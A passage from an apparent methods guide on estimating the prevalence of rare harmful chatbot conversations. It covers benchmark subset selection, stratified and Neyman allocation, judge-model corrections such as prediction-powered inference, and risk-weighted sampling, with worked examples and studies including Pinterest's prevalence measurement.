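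This bias seems to have affected most models similarly. With 20% of MMLU, *k*-center ranked the models almost as well as random selection did (a ranking similarity of 0.995, compared with 0.997). A subset can therefore show which of two models is better and still give the wrong score for both. This matters for an audit that reports prevalence, because it needs an accurate rate as well as a correct ranking.

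Pan and colleagues' own method, CoT-Core, has a language model work through each question and then embeds the question together with the reasoning. Two of their physics questions describe a spotted star at 6,000 K in similar wording, but one requires quantum statistics and the other requires the geometry of a planet crossing a star. Adding the reasoning doubled the distance between their embeddings. When the subset contained 5% of the questions, CoT-Core had a somewhat smaller error than random selection on all four benchmarks. At 20%, the two methods were practically equal on three benchmarks, and random selection was slightly better on GSM8K.

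An audit team could try something similar by having a model describe what the chatbot did in each conversation and embedding those descriptions, so that topic matters less. This might separate a chat about a sick pet that gives the wrong dose from one that gives the right dose, but only if the description identifies the dose as wrong.

### Audio models and human preference

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tested ten selection methods with 18 models that take or produce speech, on about 16,000 items from 40 tasks. They included a random baseline that gives every task an equal expected share of the sample. They measured the correlation between models' scores on the subset and on the full set.

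| Method | 50 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Best method (combined information) | 0.934 | 0.977 |
| Task-balanced random | 0.856 | 0.959 |
| Text embeddings alone | 0.877 | 0.936 |

The best method needed 67 items to reach a correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 164. That saving would be valuable to anyone paying for human reviews, but the method grouped items using text, sound, task type and the scores of earlier models, and an audit team wouldn't have those scores. Text embeddings alone did slightly better than random selection at 50 items and worse at 200.

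Gan and colleagues also checked the benchmark against people's opinions. They had 776 people each talk to one of seven models for 10 minutes and rate the experience. The full benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with overall satisfaction, and the best subset of 200 items matched that. With only seven models, though, the 95% interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. Dissatisfied users complained mainly about robotic speech, stilted conversation and long-winded answers, which the benchmark doesn't emphasize, so even a subset that reproduced the full benchmark perfectly would have missed these complaints.

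Gan and colleagues then trained a regression to predict satisfaction from the scores on individual items. Predictions from a selected subset of 100 items had a correlation of 0.978 with the satisfaction ratings, compared with 0.949 for predictions from the full benchmark. Both figures are too high, as they acknowledge, because six of the seven models in each calculation were also in the training data.

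### Does the choice of questions matter much?

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each benchmark. They randomly chose three quarters of the models as references, whose answers to every question they knew, and estimated the scores of the remaining models from 50 questions each. Because the split was random, the remaining models resembled the references.

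A very simple method did nearly as well as any. It draws 50 questions at random and predicts the full score from the answers, using a regression fitted to the reference models. If the sample contains too many easy questions, the regression can correct for this using the reference models' answers. On average, this method reduced the error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers, about as much as drawing 2.5 times as many questions would. The best method from *tinyBenchmarks*, which selects questions by clustering, reduced the error by 30%. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the most promising one reduced it by 42%.

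Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions matters relatively little and that the gain comes mostly from the prediction step. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, partly disagree. They choose questions that are informative about the total score and don't duplicate one another. On benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, this selection combined with a more flexible regression beat the random sample with regression. But they also greatly improved the older selection methods just by changing how those methods predicted the score, which supports Zhang and colleagues' main point.

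The regression needs enough reference models to learn from. Gan and colleagues used only 12 at a time, and adding a regression to a random sample lowered the correlation at 50 items from 0.86 to 0.79. They suggest that the regression had fitted quirks of those few models. Bowyer and colleagues also found that their selection method worked poorly with very few reference models.

### When the new model is different

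Developers most need a benchmark when a new model may be better than all the earlier ones. To simulate this situation, Zhang and colleagues used weaker models as references and estimated the scores of the strongest. Most methods then failed to beat a plain average over random questions. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the regression more than halved the error when the reference models covered the full range of scores. When all the reference models scored below 80%, the regression still helped with similar models but became much less accurate for better ones.

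The regression captures how weak models' results on the sampled questions relate to their total scores, and that relationship can change for stronger models. For example, a question that only the best of the weak models could answer may be easy for every strong one. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their subsets on models much better or worse than the reference models, since such a model might pass or fail every question in the subset. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses features of the benchmark and the model, along with how much different predictors disagree, to estimate how reliable each predicted score is.

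One method in Zhang and colleagues' study, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on every question from the reference models' results, then uses the random sample to correct the predictions. Suppose a new model gets 60% of the sampled questions right, and the predictions average 70% for those questions and 65% for the rest. The sampled questions seem about 5 points easier, so the estimate falls to about 55%. If the predictions were all 10 points too high, the estimate would be the same, because the adjustment uses only the difference between the two averages.

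The gains from AIPW were modest and shrank as the new models became less similar to the old ones. Bowyer and colleagues also found that this type of correction works best for stronger models, though it does worse than their own method when the new models resemble the old ones. The correction depends on selecting questions at random, because otherwise the predictions could be systematically worse for questions outside the sample than for those in it.

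In an audit, a chatbot update is the equivalent of a new model, and it leaves the team with the least reason to trust what it learned before. For familiar models, the plain random average was less accurate than the best methods, but Zhang and colleagues found that its accuracy didn't depend on how similar the new model was to the old ones.

### How much carries over to an audit?

These studies estimate averages of common events, but an audit often looks for rare ones. An error of 2 points is small for a model that scores 70%, but it is 12 times the prevalence of harm in the example deployment. A team that read nothing and reported a prevalence of zero would be off by only 0.164 points. This is less than any average error in Pan and colleagues' results, even though the audit would be useless.

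Even the best gains would be too small for a team to measure a rare harm's prevalence precisely within its budget. A team needs about 61,000 random conversations to measure the example's prevalence with a standard error of a tenth of its value. If it could somehow get the full 37% reduction in error that Zhang and colleagues found, it would still need about 24,000, or 80 times its budget.

A team with a million real conversations probably couldn't get that reduction, because Anchor Points, item response theory and the regressions all require other models' results on the same items. Benchmarks provide these because every model answers the same questions, but each real conversation happens only once. The team could have several older models reply to its prompts, but it would then have to label all of those replies, in practice with a judge model. Without such labels, it could use only the methods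 that rely on text. These clearly beat random selection in Yao and colleagues' study, often did worse in Pan and colleagues', and did worse at 200 items in Gan and colleagues'.

Most benchmarks also come with correct answers, so a computer can score them. An audit depends on human verdicts, and reviewers disagree or overlook things. A poorly chosen subset is also much easier to detect on a benchmark. With 20% of MMLU, about 2,800 questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of under 1 point, but *k*-means was off by 2.5 points on average. Pan and colleagues could see this because they had the models' results on the other 80%. The formula is valid for a random sample, but an audit team that used it for a *k*-means subset would be too confident and would have no way of finding out.

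The evidence is more relevant to common behavior. If a chatbot flatters users in 20% of conversations, estimating that rate is much like estimating a benchmark score, and spreading the reviews across topics could plausibly help. But Pan and colleagues' results on MMLU show that selecting items based on their text can give a worse estimate than randomly sampling the same number.

None of these studies tested the selection of harmful transcripts. Yao and colleagues' 35 benchmarks cover tool use, coding, following instructions, knowledge and mathematics, but not safety. Adding a safety benchmark wouldn't be enough, because safety benchmarks usually consist of prompts that invite harm, which makes harm far more common in them than in real traffic.

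A direct test would need a large collection of ordinary transcripts, all labeled by people. Each method would choose 300 without seeing the labels, and the researchers would count the harmful conversations and the different kinds of harm in each selection. They would also have to repeat the random draw many times. At the example deployment's prevalence, most random samples of 300 contain no harmful conversations, so almost any method could beat a single random sample by luck.

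## How does stratified sampling divide the reviews?

Stratified sampling divides the sampling frame into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. This lets the team decide how many conversations it reads from each risk band. In the example deployment, the high-risk band makes up 0.5% of the traffic, so a simple random sample of 300 contains only one or two conversations from that band on average. A stratified sample is still a probability sample, so the team can estimate prevalence without bias even if the risk scores behind the bands are poor.

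### The stratified estimate

The team has to define the strata before anyone starts reading, and it must know how many transcripts each one contains. Let *W*<sub>*h*</sub> be the share of the frame in stratum *h*, and let *p̂*<sub>*h*</sub> be the share of that stratum's reviewed transcripts that turn out to be harmful. The estimated prevalence is

*p̂* = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *W*<sub>*h*</sub> · *p̂*<sub>*h*</sub>

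Suppose reviewers read 202 conversations from the low band, 67 from the middle and 30 from the high, and find 0, 1 and 6 harmful ones. The estimate is

0.95 × 0/202 + 0.045 × 1/67 + 0.005 × 6/30 = 0.167%

which is very close to the true 0.164%. If the team forgot the weights and divided 7 by 299, it would report 2.3%.

When the team reads only a small part of each stratum, the variance of the estimate is

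Var(*p̂*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *W*<sub>*h*</sub>² · *p*<sub>*h*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*h*</sub>) / *n*<sub>*h*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*h*</sub> is the true harm rate in the stratum and *n*<sub>*h*</sub> is the number of reviews there. Only variation inside the strata appears in this formula. In a simple random sample, the number of high-band conversations also varies by chance, which adds to the error. Here the team fixes that number.

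A team can also use strata for purposes other than measuring prevalence, as long as it keeps the results separate. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), on labeling expressions of grievance in several languages, uses a uniform random sample to measure prevalence. It adds two samples to test a word list. One contains sentences the list scored at 0.30 or more, to see how often the list is right, and the other contains sentences scored at 0.05 or less, to see what it misses. These two samples couldn't measure prevalence on their own because they exclude all sentences scored between 0.05 and 0.30.

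### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

Under proportional allocation, a stratum with 95% of the traffic gets 95% of the reviews. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934, minimizes the variance for a given total number of reviews *n*:

*n*<sub>*h*</sub> = *n* · *W*<sub>*h*</sub>*σ*<sub>*h*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *W*<sub>*j*</sub>*σ*<sub>*j*</sub>

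Here *σ*<sub>*h*</sub> is the standard deviation within the stratum, which for a yes-or-no label is √(*p*<sub>*h*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*h*</sub>)). One more review in a stratum lowers the variance by about *W*<sub>*h*</sub>²*σ*<sub>*h*</sub>²/*n*<sub>*h*</sub>². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the team could lower the total variance by moving a review to the stratum with the larger reduction. The best division therefore makes the reductions equal, which happens when *n*<sub>*h*</sub> is proportional to *W*<sub>*h*</sub>*σ*<sub>*h*</sub>.

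| Band | Share *W* | Standard deviation *σ* | *W* × *σ* | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.0134 | 202 |
| Middle | 0.045 | 0.099 | 0.0045 | 67 |
| High | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.0020 | 30 |

Rounding down leaves one review unassigned. The low band gets two thirds of the reviews because it contains nearly all of the traffic, even though harm is very rare there.

| Design | Reviews (low, middle, high) | Standard error, percentage points | Harmful conversations expected |
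|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Left to chance | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Proportional | 285, 13.5, 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Equal | 100, 100, 100 | 0.14 | 21 |
| Neyman | 202, 67, 30 | 0.11 | 6.7 |

Proportional allocation barely helps, and its standard error depends on how the team rounds the number of high-band reviews. Rounding to two gives a standard error of 0.20 points, and rounding to one gives 0.25, which is worse than simple random sampling. Neyman allocation halves the standard error of simple random sampling, so its 300 reviews are as precise as about 1,240 random ones. With equal allocation, the team finds three times as many harmful conversations as with Neyman allocation but estimates prevalence less precisely, because it reads only 100 conversations from the low band.

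Even the best of these gives only a rough estimate, since its standard error of 0.11 percentage points is about 70% of the prevalence. Neyman allocation would need nearly 15,000 reviews, about 50 times the budget, to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the prevalence. A simple random sample would need 61,000 for the same precision.

### Choosing the strata

With proportional allocation, stratifying lowers the variance by

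(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *W*<sub>*h*</sub>(*p*<sub>*h*</sub> − *p*)²

compared with a simple random sample. If every stratum has the same harm rate, this is zero. Neyman allocation can't help in that case either. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label depends only on its rate, so equal rates mean equal standard deviations, and the Neyman formula gives the same division as the proportional one.

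When harm is rare, stratifying helps much only if the harm rates differ a lot between strata. Suppose half of the traffic is in English with a harm rate of 0.11%, and the other half is in other languages with a rate of 0.22%. With this twofold difference, proportional allocation would lower the variance by only about 0.02%, and Neyman allocation by about 3%. The risk bands lower it much more because the high band contains 61% of the harm but only 0.5% of the traffic.

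The rate of harmful conversations probably differs somewhat by topic, language, length and product. A chatbot may give bad advice about medication more often than about recipes, and its safety training may be weaker in some languages. A long conversation contains more replies that could go wrong, and a product that can run commands can do more kinds of damage than a plain chat window. A team may also want these strata for other reasons, for example to report a figure for each language or to send Portuguese conversations to people who read Portuguese. The separate figures will be imprecise, though. With 300 reviews spread evenly over ten languages, a language with no harmful conversations among its 30 would have an upper limit of 9.5% on its rate of harmful conversations.

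A judge model's score is the most promising basis for strata because it is meant to predict what the reviewers will decide. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using four datasets in which people had already labeled every item. They hid the labels, revealed only those for the items each sampling method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the average of all the labels.

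| Dataset | Items | What people judged | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | Which of two replies is better | Two judge models, Mistral and Qwen |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | Which of two replies is better | The same two judges |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | Which of two replies is better | The same two judges |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 for each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports an answer | A released automatic checker |

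In the main tests, each method used human labels for up to a quarter of the items. The researchers sorted the items by score, cut them into ten bins of equal size, sampled from each bin in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human labels. They measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value.

HelpSteer3's items come in four task groups (code, general, multilingual and STEM), so we can compare strata based on topic with strata based on score. Sampling from the task groups alone gave an error 42% higher than also dividing each group into ten bins by Mistral's score, and 62% higher than doing so with Qwen's. Leaving out the score bins raised the error by 7–40% for the other two sets of reply comparisons, and by 48% to nearly 200% for the question-answering systems. The advantage of the bins disappeared when the researchers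 shuffled the scores at random, so the gain came from the information in the scores.

When harm is rare, the team should use smaller bins at the top of the risk-score range instead of bins of equal size. If it cut the example deployment into ten equal bins by risk score, the top bin would contain the high band, the middle band and 50,000 conversations from the low band, and its harm rate would be only 1.5%. Even with Neyman allocation, the standard error would be 0.14 points instead of 0.11, and the team could expect to find 2.2 harmful conversations instead of 6.7.

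More strata aren't always better. Ten topics, five languages and ten score bins make 500 combinations, which is more than the number of reviews, and the estimate has no data for a stratum without reviews. The team needs at least two reviews in a stratum to calculate its variance. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, ten bins in each task group made 40 strata, 30 of which got only two labels. Five bins per group gave a slightly lower error than ten with Qwen's scores.

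### Guessing the harm rates

Neyman allocation requires the harm rate in each stratum, which the team has to guess because the audit is meant to measure it. Suppose the team guesses correctly for the middle and high bands but not for the low band, where the true rate is 0.02%.

| Guessed rate in the low band | Reviews in the low band | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002% | 52 | 0.19 |
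| 0.002% | 119 | 0.13 |
| 0.02% (correct) | 202 | 0.11 |
| 0.2% | 260 | 0.13 |
| 2% | 286 | 0.19 |

A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten loses little precision, and one that is wrong by a factor of 100 is still more precise than simple random sampling. The danger is that the team will be almost certain a stratum is clean and review too little of it. If the team gave the low band only 10 reviews and split the rest between the other two, the standard error would be 0.43 points, almost twice that of a simple random sample.

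Judge models can be overconfident in this way. Liu and colleagues set the quotas from the judges' own probabilities. If an automatic checker gives an answer a 90% chance of being supported, the implied variance of the label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. At 99.9% the variance is only 0.001, so answers with such scores get very few human labels. For one question-answering system, the scores in the top bin were almost 1, but people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. The formula cut that bin's quota from 25 labels to 5, and the mean squared error rose by 71.7%. For another system, the five lowest bins really were uniform, and moving labels out of them cut the error by 49.5%.

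These quotas lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems. Liu and colleagues found that making the judges' probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 comparisons, while making them more moderate lowered it in 20. Lower error didn't always mean better decisions. With 250 labels per system, the quotas based on scores identified the best of the 19 systems 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. A team that wants to know which of several chatbot versions is safest should therefore also test how often its sampling plan identifies the safest one.

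A simple precaution, which requires no guesses about harm rates, is to divide half of the reviews among the bands in proportion to size and the other half equally. In the example, this gives 192, 57 and 51 reviews, a standard error of 0.12 points, and about 11 harmful conversations. The result is this close to the optimum partly because of the example's particular numbers. But whatever the true rates are, each band gets at least half of its proportional share, so the variance is at most twice that of proportional allocation, apart from rounding.

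### Pilot samples

Instead of guessing the rates, the team could use some of its reviews as a pilot, estimate the rates from those, and allocate the remaining reviews accordingly. However, a small pilot can lead to a poor allocation. Researchers have studied this problem in experiments, where the treatment and control groups act as strata and the researcher decides how many people to put in each. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that an allocation based on a small pilot can give less precise estimates than an even split, especially when outcomes vary about equally within the two groups or when extreme outcomes are common.

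*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes the most extreme failure, which occurs when all the pilot outcomes in a group are the same. The group's estimated variance is then zero, so the formula gives it no further observations. With pilots of 30 people, this made the average loss of precision infinite in six of nine simulated settings.

When harm is rare, a team should expect identical pilot outcomes within some bands. If it reads 20 conversations from each band as a pilot, there is about an 80% chance that it finds harm in the high band and none in the other two. The formula would then give all 240 remaining reviews to the high band. A team that planned this division of 20, 20 and 260 reviews from the start would have a standard error of 0.32 points, worse than with simple random sampling.

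Yamin proposes considering every variance that the pilot hasn't ruled out and choosing the allocation with the best worst case. If 20 reviews in the low band find no harm, a harm rate of 14% there is still possible, so a rule like this would probably keep the audit close to proportional allocation. Yamin also suggests a pilot of roughly *n*<sup>2/3</sup> observations, which would be 45 out of 300. That figure comes from experiments with two groups and is only a loose guide for an audit.

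Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the label budget for pilots, set the remaining quotas from the variation in the pilot labels, and averaged all the labels within each bin. For the question-answering systems, this method beat proportional allocation in 14 of 19 cases but did worse than quotas based on the scores alone in all 19. Averaging the pilot-based and score-based quotas gave a lower error than score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems. For the comparisons between replies, this averaging helped in only one of eight cases.

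Under the averaged quotas, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time, depending on the system. With quotas based on the pilot alone, they contained it only 75–91% of the time.

One cause is bias, because the pilot's results affect how much weight they later receive. Suppose a stratum has a harm rate of 10%, and the team reads 10 of its transcripts as a pilot. If the team finds no harm, it stops and reports 0%. If it finds any, it reads another 90 and reports the rate across all 100. The team has a 35% chance of finding no harm in the pilot, and that result then becomes the whole estimate. If the team does find harm, the pilot makes up only a tenth of the final sample. As a result, the estimate averages 6.9% instead of 10%.

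The other cause is that the estimated standard error is usually too small. Liu and colleagues also used an estimator that avoids the bias, and its intervals still contained the true value only 85–93% of the time. Its variance estimate was right on average, but only because a few very large values offset many small ones. For a typical system, the median estimate was well below the true variance.

Allocations fixed in advance can have this problem too. In the example deployment, 96% of Neyman samples contain no harmful conversation from the low band. The usual formula then gives that band a variance of zero, although it contributes two thirds of the real variance. As a result, the team would typically report a standard error of about 0.07 points instead of 0.11.

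### Correcting the estimate with a judge's labels

So far the judge's scores have only helped choose which transcripts people read. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, also uses the judge's labels in the estimate itself. Like AIPW in the benchmark studies, it averages the predictions for every item and then corrects that average by the mean error in a random sample. If *Ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the judge's label for transcript *i* and *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the human one, the estimate is

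*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>all</sub> *Ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ<sub>sample</sub> (*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *Ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that this formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in the 1970s. PPI++, a later version of PPI, multiplies the judge's labels by a weight *λ* that shrinks toward zero when the judge is poor. It matches another survey method, the generalized regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same parallels. The connection is useful because survey statisticians have long worked on questions such as how to allocate a sample.

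The variance of the PPI estimate is roughly the variance of the judge's errors, *Y* − *Ŷ*, divided by *n*. When harm is rare, even a good judge makes errors nearly as often as harm occurs. A judge that catches 80% of the harmful conversations in the example deployment and flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would miss 328 harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. With 300 random reviews, using this judge lowers the standard error only from 0.23 to 0.21 points. The best possible *λ* would lower it to 0.17, but the team has to estimate *λ* from its sample. If the reviewers find no harm, as happens in 61% of samples, the estimated *λ* and the estimated prevalence are both zero.

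Mozer also warns against using a single correction for two groups that the team wants to compare. If the judge is harsher on the new version of a chatbot than on the old one, a shared correction leaves that difference in the result no matter how many reviews the team adds, so each version needs its own correction.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate together with the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, restricting the last two to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This introduces some bias but reduces random error. A version that does this separately for different levels of judge confidence had a mean squared error up to roughly 30% lower than that of the best competing method, and the gains were largest when there were few human labels.

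This approach would also be less reliable when harm is rare. The imagined judge flags 0.231% of all conversations. If the team knows that the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it can calculate the correct prevalence of 0.164%. If it believes the rate is 0.2%, it gets 0.04%. A sample of 300 is too small to distinguish between those two false-alarm rates.

### Combining strata with the correction

The stratified form of PPI applies the correction separately in each stratum and then takes the weighted average. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that with proportional allocation and the same *λ* in every stratum, its variance is never higher than that of ordinary PPI in large samples. The two variances are equal only if neither the average human label nor the average judge label differs between strata. On a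 dataset of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings with stratified PPI gave about as narrow an interval as 600 human ratings alone.

Much of that benefit may come from the strata alone. Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible linear correction for each score bin using all of the human labels, which a real team wouldn't have. After stratifying into ten bins, even this ideal correction lowered the mean squared error by only 1.00–5.27%. Without score bins, realistic corrections had lowered it by up to 38% in the comparisons between replies. The bins and the correction both use the scores, so the correction adds little after stratifying. When the researchers fitted a separate correction in each of the ten bins from the sampled labels, the error in those comparisons rose by 3–9%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling from five to ten score bins and a weighted average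 of the human labels.

If the team uses a correction, strata with different harm rates are not necessarily the best choice. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, prove that under proportional allocation, the gain from stratifying comes almost entirely from differences between strata in the judge's average error. Transcripts that the judge scores too harshly should therefore be in a different stratum from those it scores too leniently, even if both groups contain the same amount of harm. In their simulations, stratifying did not help when the judge's errors were the same everywhere, but it had almost no downside.

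They also tried the method on two collections of school essays that people had already graded, one with 5,294 essays and one with 25,996. ChatGPT's grades for these essays had correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 with the human ones. Its grades were too high throughout, especially for the essays it rated highest. In the larger collection, they were also further above the human grades for short essays than for long ones with the same predicted grade. The researchers therefore formed strata from ChatGPT's grade alone in the first collection, and from grade and length in the second. With 30% of the essays graded by people, stratifying reduced the variance by about 20% compared with the same correction on a simple random sample.

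Neyman allocation improved very little on proportional allocation, even though Mozer and colleagues calculated it from the true variances. In the first collection, the variance of ChatGPT's errors ranged only from 0.56 to 0.77 across the strata, so the best allocation was close to the proportional one. They recommend proportional allocation as the default, as Liu and colleagues do.

That advice suits grades and preferences, which vary in every stratum, much better than it suits rare harm. In the example deployment, the standard deviation in the high band is 28 times that in the low band. A team using proportional allocation would read only one or two of the 5,000 conversations that contain most of the harm.

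## Can a risk score steer the sample without biasing it?

Within a stratum, every conversation has the same chance of selection, even if some have much higher risk scores than others. A team can instead base each conversation's chance on its score and correct the estimate afterward with weights. The estimate is then right on average, however bad the scores are. But bad scores make it less precise, and with 300 reviews it can become too imprecise to use.

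### Weighting by inverse probability

Suppose a team makes *n* draws from *N* conversations, returning each one to the pool before the next draw. Conversation *i* has a chance *q*<sub>*i*</sub> on each draw, and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator of prevalence uses the same weights as sensitivity sampling:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) · (1/*n*) Σ<sub>draws</sub> *y*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>

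The Horvitz–Thompson estimator also works without returning anything to the pool. It counts each selected conversation once and divides by its inclusion probability *π*<sub>*i*</sub>:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>sample</sub> *y*<sub>*i*</sub>/*π*<sub>*i*</sub>

To prove that this is unbiased, let *I*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if conversation *i* enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. Its average value E[*I*<sub>*i*</sub>] is *π*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the average estimate is

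(1/*N*) Σ<sub>all</sub> E[*I*<sub>*i*</sub>] · *y*<sub>*i*</sub>/*π*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>all</sub> *π*<sub>*i*</sub> · *y*<sub>*i*</sub>/*π*<sub>*i*</sub>

= (1/*N*) Σ<sub>all</sub> *y*<sub>*i*</sub>

which is the true prevalence. The proof assumes nothing about where the probabilities came from.

Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* checks this with three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat and are drawn with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. With two draws, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimates of total production range from 30 to 50, but they average 42, the true total, over all possible samples. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates also average 42 but vary more. In an audit that reads 300 conversations out of a million, repeat draws are rare, so the two estimators nearly agree.

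The proof fails if any *π*<sub>*i*</sub> is zero, because conversation *i* then adds nothing to the average estimate even if it is harmful. Aronow and Samii note in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that such a design rules out unbiased estimates of totals.

A team that filters transcripts before sampling gives the ones it removes no chance of selection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how using AI may disempower people, used a small Claude model to screen out conversations before a larger one classified the rest. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screener removed 78% of them, including 12% of those in which the larger model detected moderate or severe signs of disempowerment or of factors that amplify it. Such screening may be a sensible way to reduce computation, but an audit that sampled only the remaining conversations would miss that 12% however many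 it read, and nothing in the sample would reveal the gap. Giving the screened-out conversations a small chance of selection would fix this.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

The image-sharing site Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which estimates the share of views that go to posts violating a given policy. A post with 1,000 views therefore counts 1,000 times as much as a post with one. A language model labels the sampled posts, and people check some of its labels.

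Each post gets a sampling weight

*w* = *C*<sup>*ν*</sup> (*s*<sup>*γ*</sup> + *ε*)

where *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The chance of selection on each draw is the post's weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponents *ν* (nu) and *γ* (gamma) control how strongly the sample favors popular posts and risky ones. If both are 0, the sample is uniform. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant *ε* is a floor that keeps every chance above zero, and a post without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median.

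To sample from a stream of tens of millions of posts, the system draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each post and calculates a key, −log(*U*)/*w*, where *w* is the post's weight. It keeps the posts with the smallest keys, so it only has to store the current sample as it goes through the stream. A post with four times the weight has a key a quarter as large on average, which makes it more likely to be kept. If *τ* is the largest key in the final sample, a post's inclusion probability is approximately 1 − exp(−*wτ*).

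Pinterest then estimates prevalence as a ratio:

*p̂* = Σ<sub>draws</sub> (*C*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>draws</sub> (*C*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The numerator of the ratio estimates the number of views of violating posts, and the denominator estimates the number of all views. If the sample contains too many posts with large weights, both estimates go up and the errors partly cancel. This kind of ratio is slightly biased, but *Worth Weighting?* (2017), on weights in survey experiments, reports that the ratio's overall error is often smaller than that of the plain Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The same sample can also provide estimates for each country or each part of the site, because the system stores how many of a post's views came from each.

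Unequal weights usually cost precision. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>²

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of item *i* in the estimate, here *C*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>. With 300 equal weights, it is 300. If one weight is far larger than all the others together, it is close to 1.

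To set up measurement for a new policy, the team decides how small a change in prevalence it needs to detect and calculates the effective sample size required. It tries *γ* = 0 and *γ* = 1 for a few days, then raises *γ* until the sample contains enough violations, while keeping the effective sample size above the target.

Dobi and colleagues tested different values of the exponent *γ* on 300,000 simulated posts, about 0.5% of which violated the policy, with 10,000 draws per sample. Raising *γ* from 0 to 1 made the 95% interval about 46% narrower, an improvement that would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of draws. With *γ* = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with *γ* = 1 because a few posts with very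 large weights dominated each estimate.

They also simulated an outdated risk score. The interval widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, as expected from the proof.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, but it reports that using the score raised the share of violations in its samples by factors of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. Those factors alone aren't enough to work out how much more precise the estimates became.

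### How closely to follow the score

The example deployment shows how different the two can be. Suppose each conversation's risk score equals the harm rate in its band (0.02%, 1% or 20%). Every conversation counts once, and the team uses the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator with 300 draws.

| Sampling chance | Average reviews (low, middle, high) | Standard error, percentage points | Harmful conversations expected |
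|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (*γ* = 0) | 285, 13.5, 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Square root of the score (*γ* = ½) | 200, 67, 33 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| Proportional to the score (*γ* = 1) | 35, 82, 183 | 0.23 | 37 |
| Square of the score (*γ* = 2) | 0.06, 6.6, 293 | 5.7 | 59 |
| Half uniform, half proportional | 160, 48, 92 | 0.13 | 19 |

Sampling in proportion to a perfect score finds 76 times as many harmful conversations as uniform sampling, but the prevalence estimate is no more precise. This would be true with any other harm rates too. If *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the true chance that conversation *i* is harmful, the variance is

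Var(*p̂*) = (1/*n*) [ (1/*N*²) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*² ]

The first term in the brackets is *p* whether *q*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1/*N* or *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is proportional to *s*<sub>*i*</sub>. The variance is smallest when *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is proportional to the square root of *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, which divides the reviews almost the same way as Neyman allocation.

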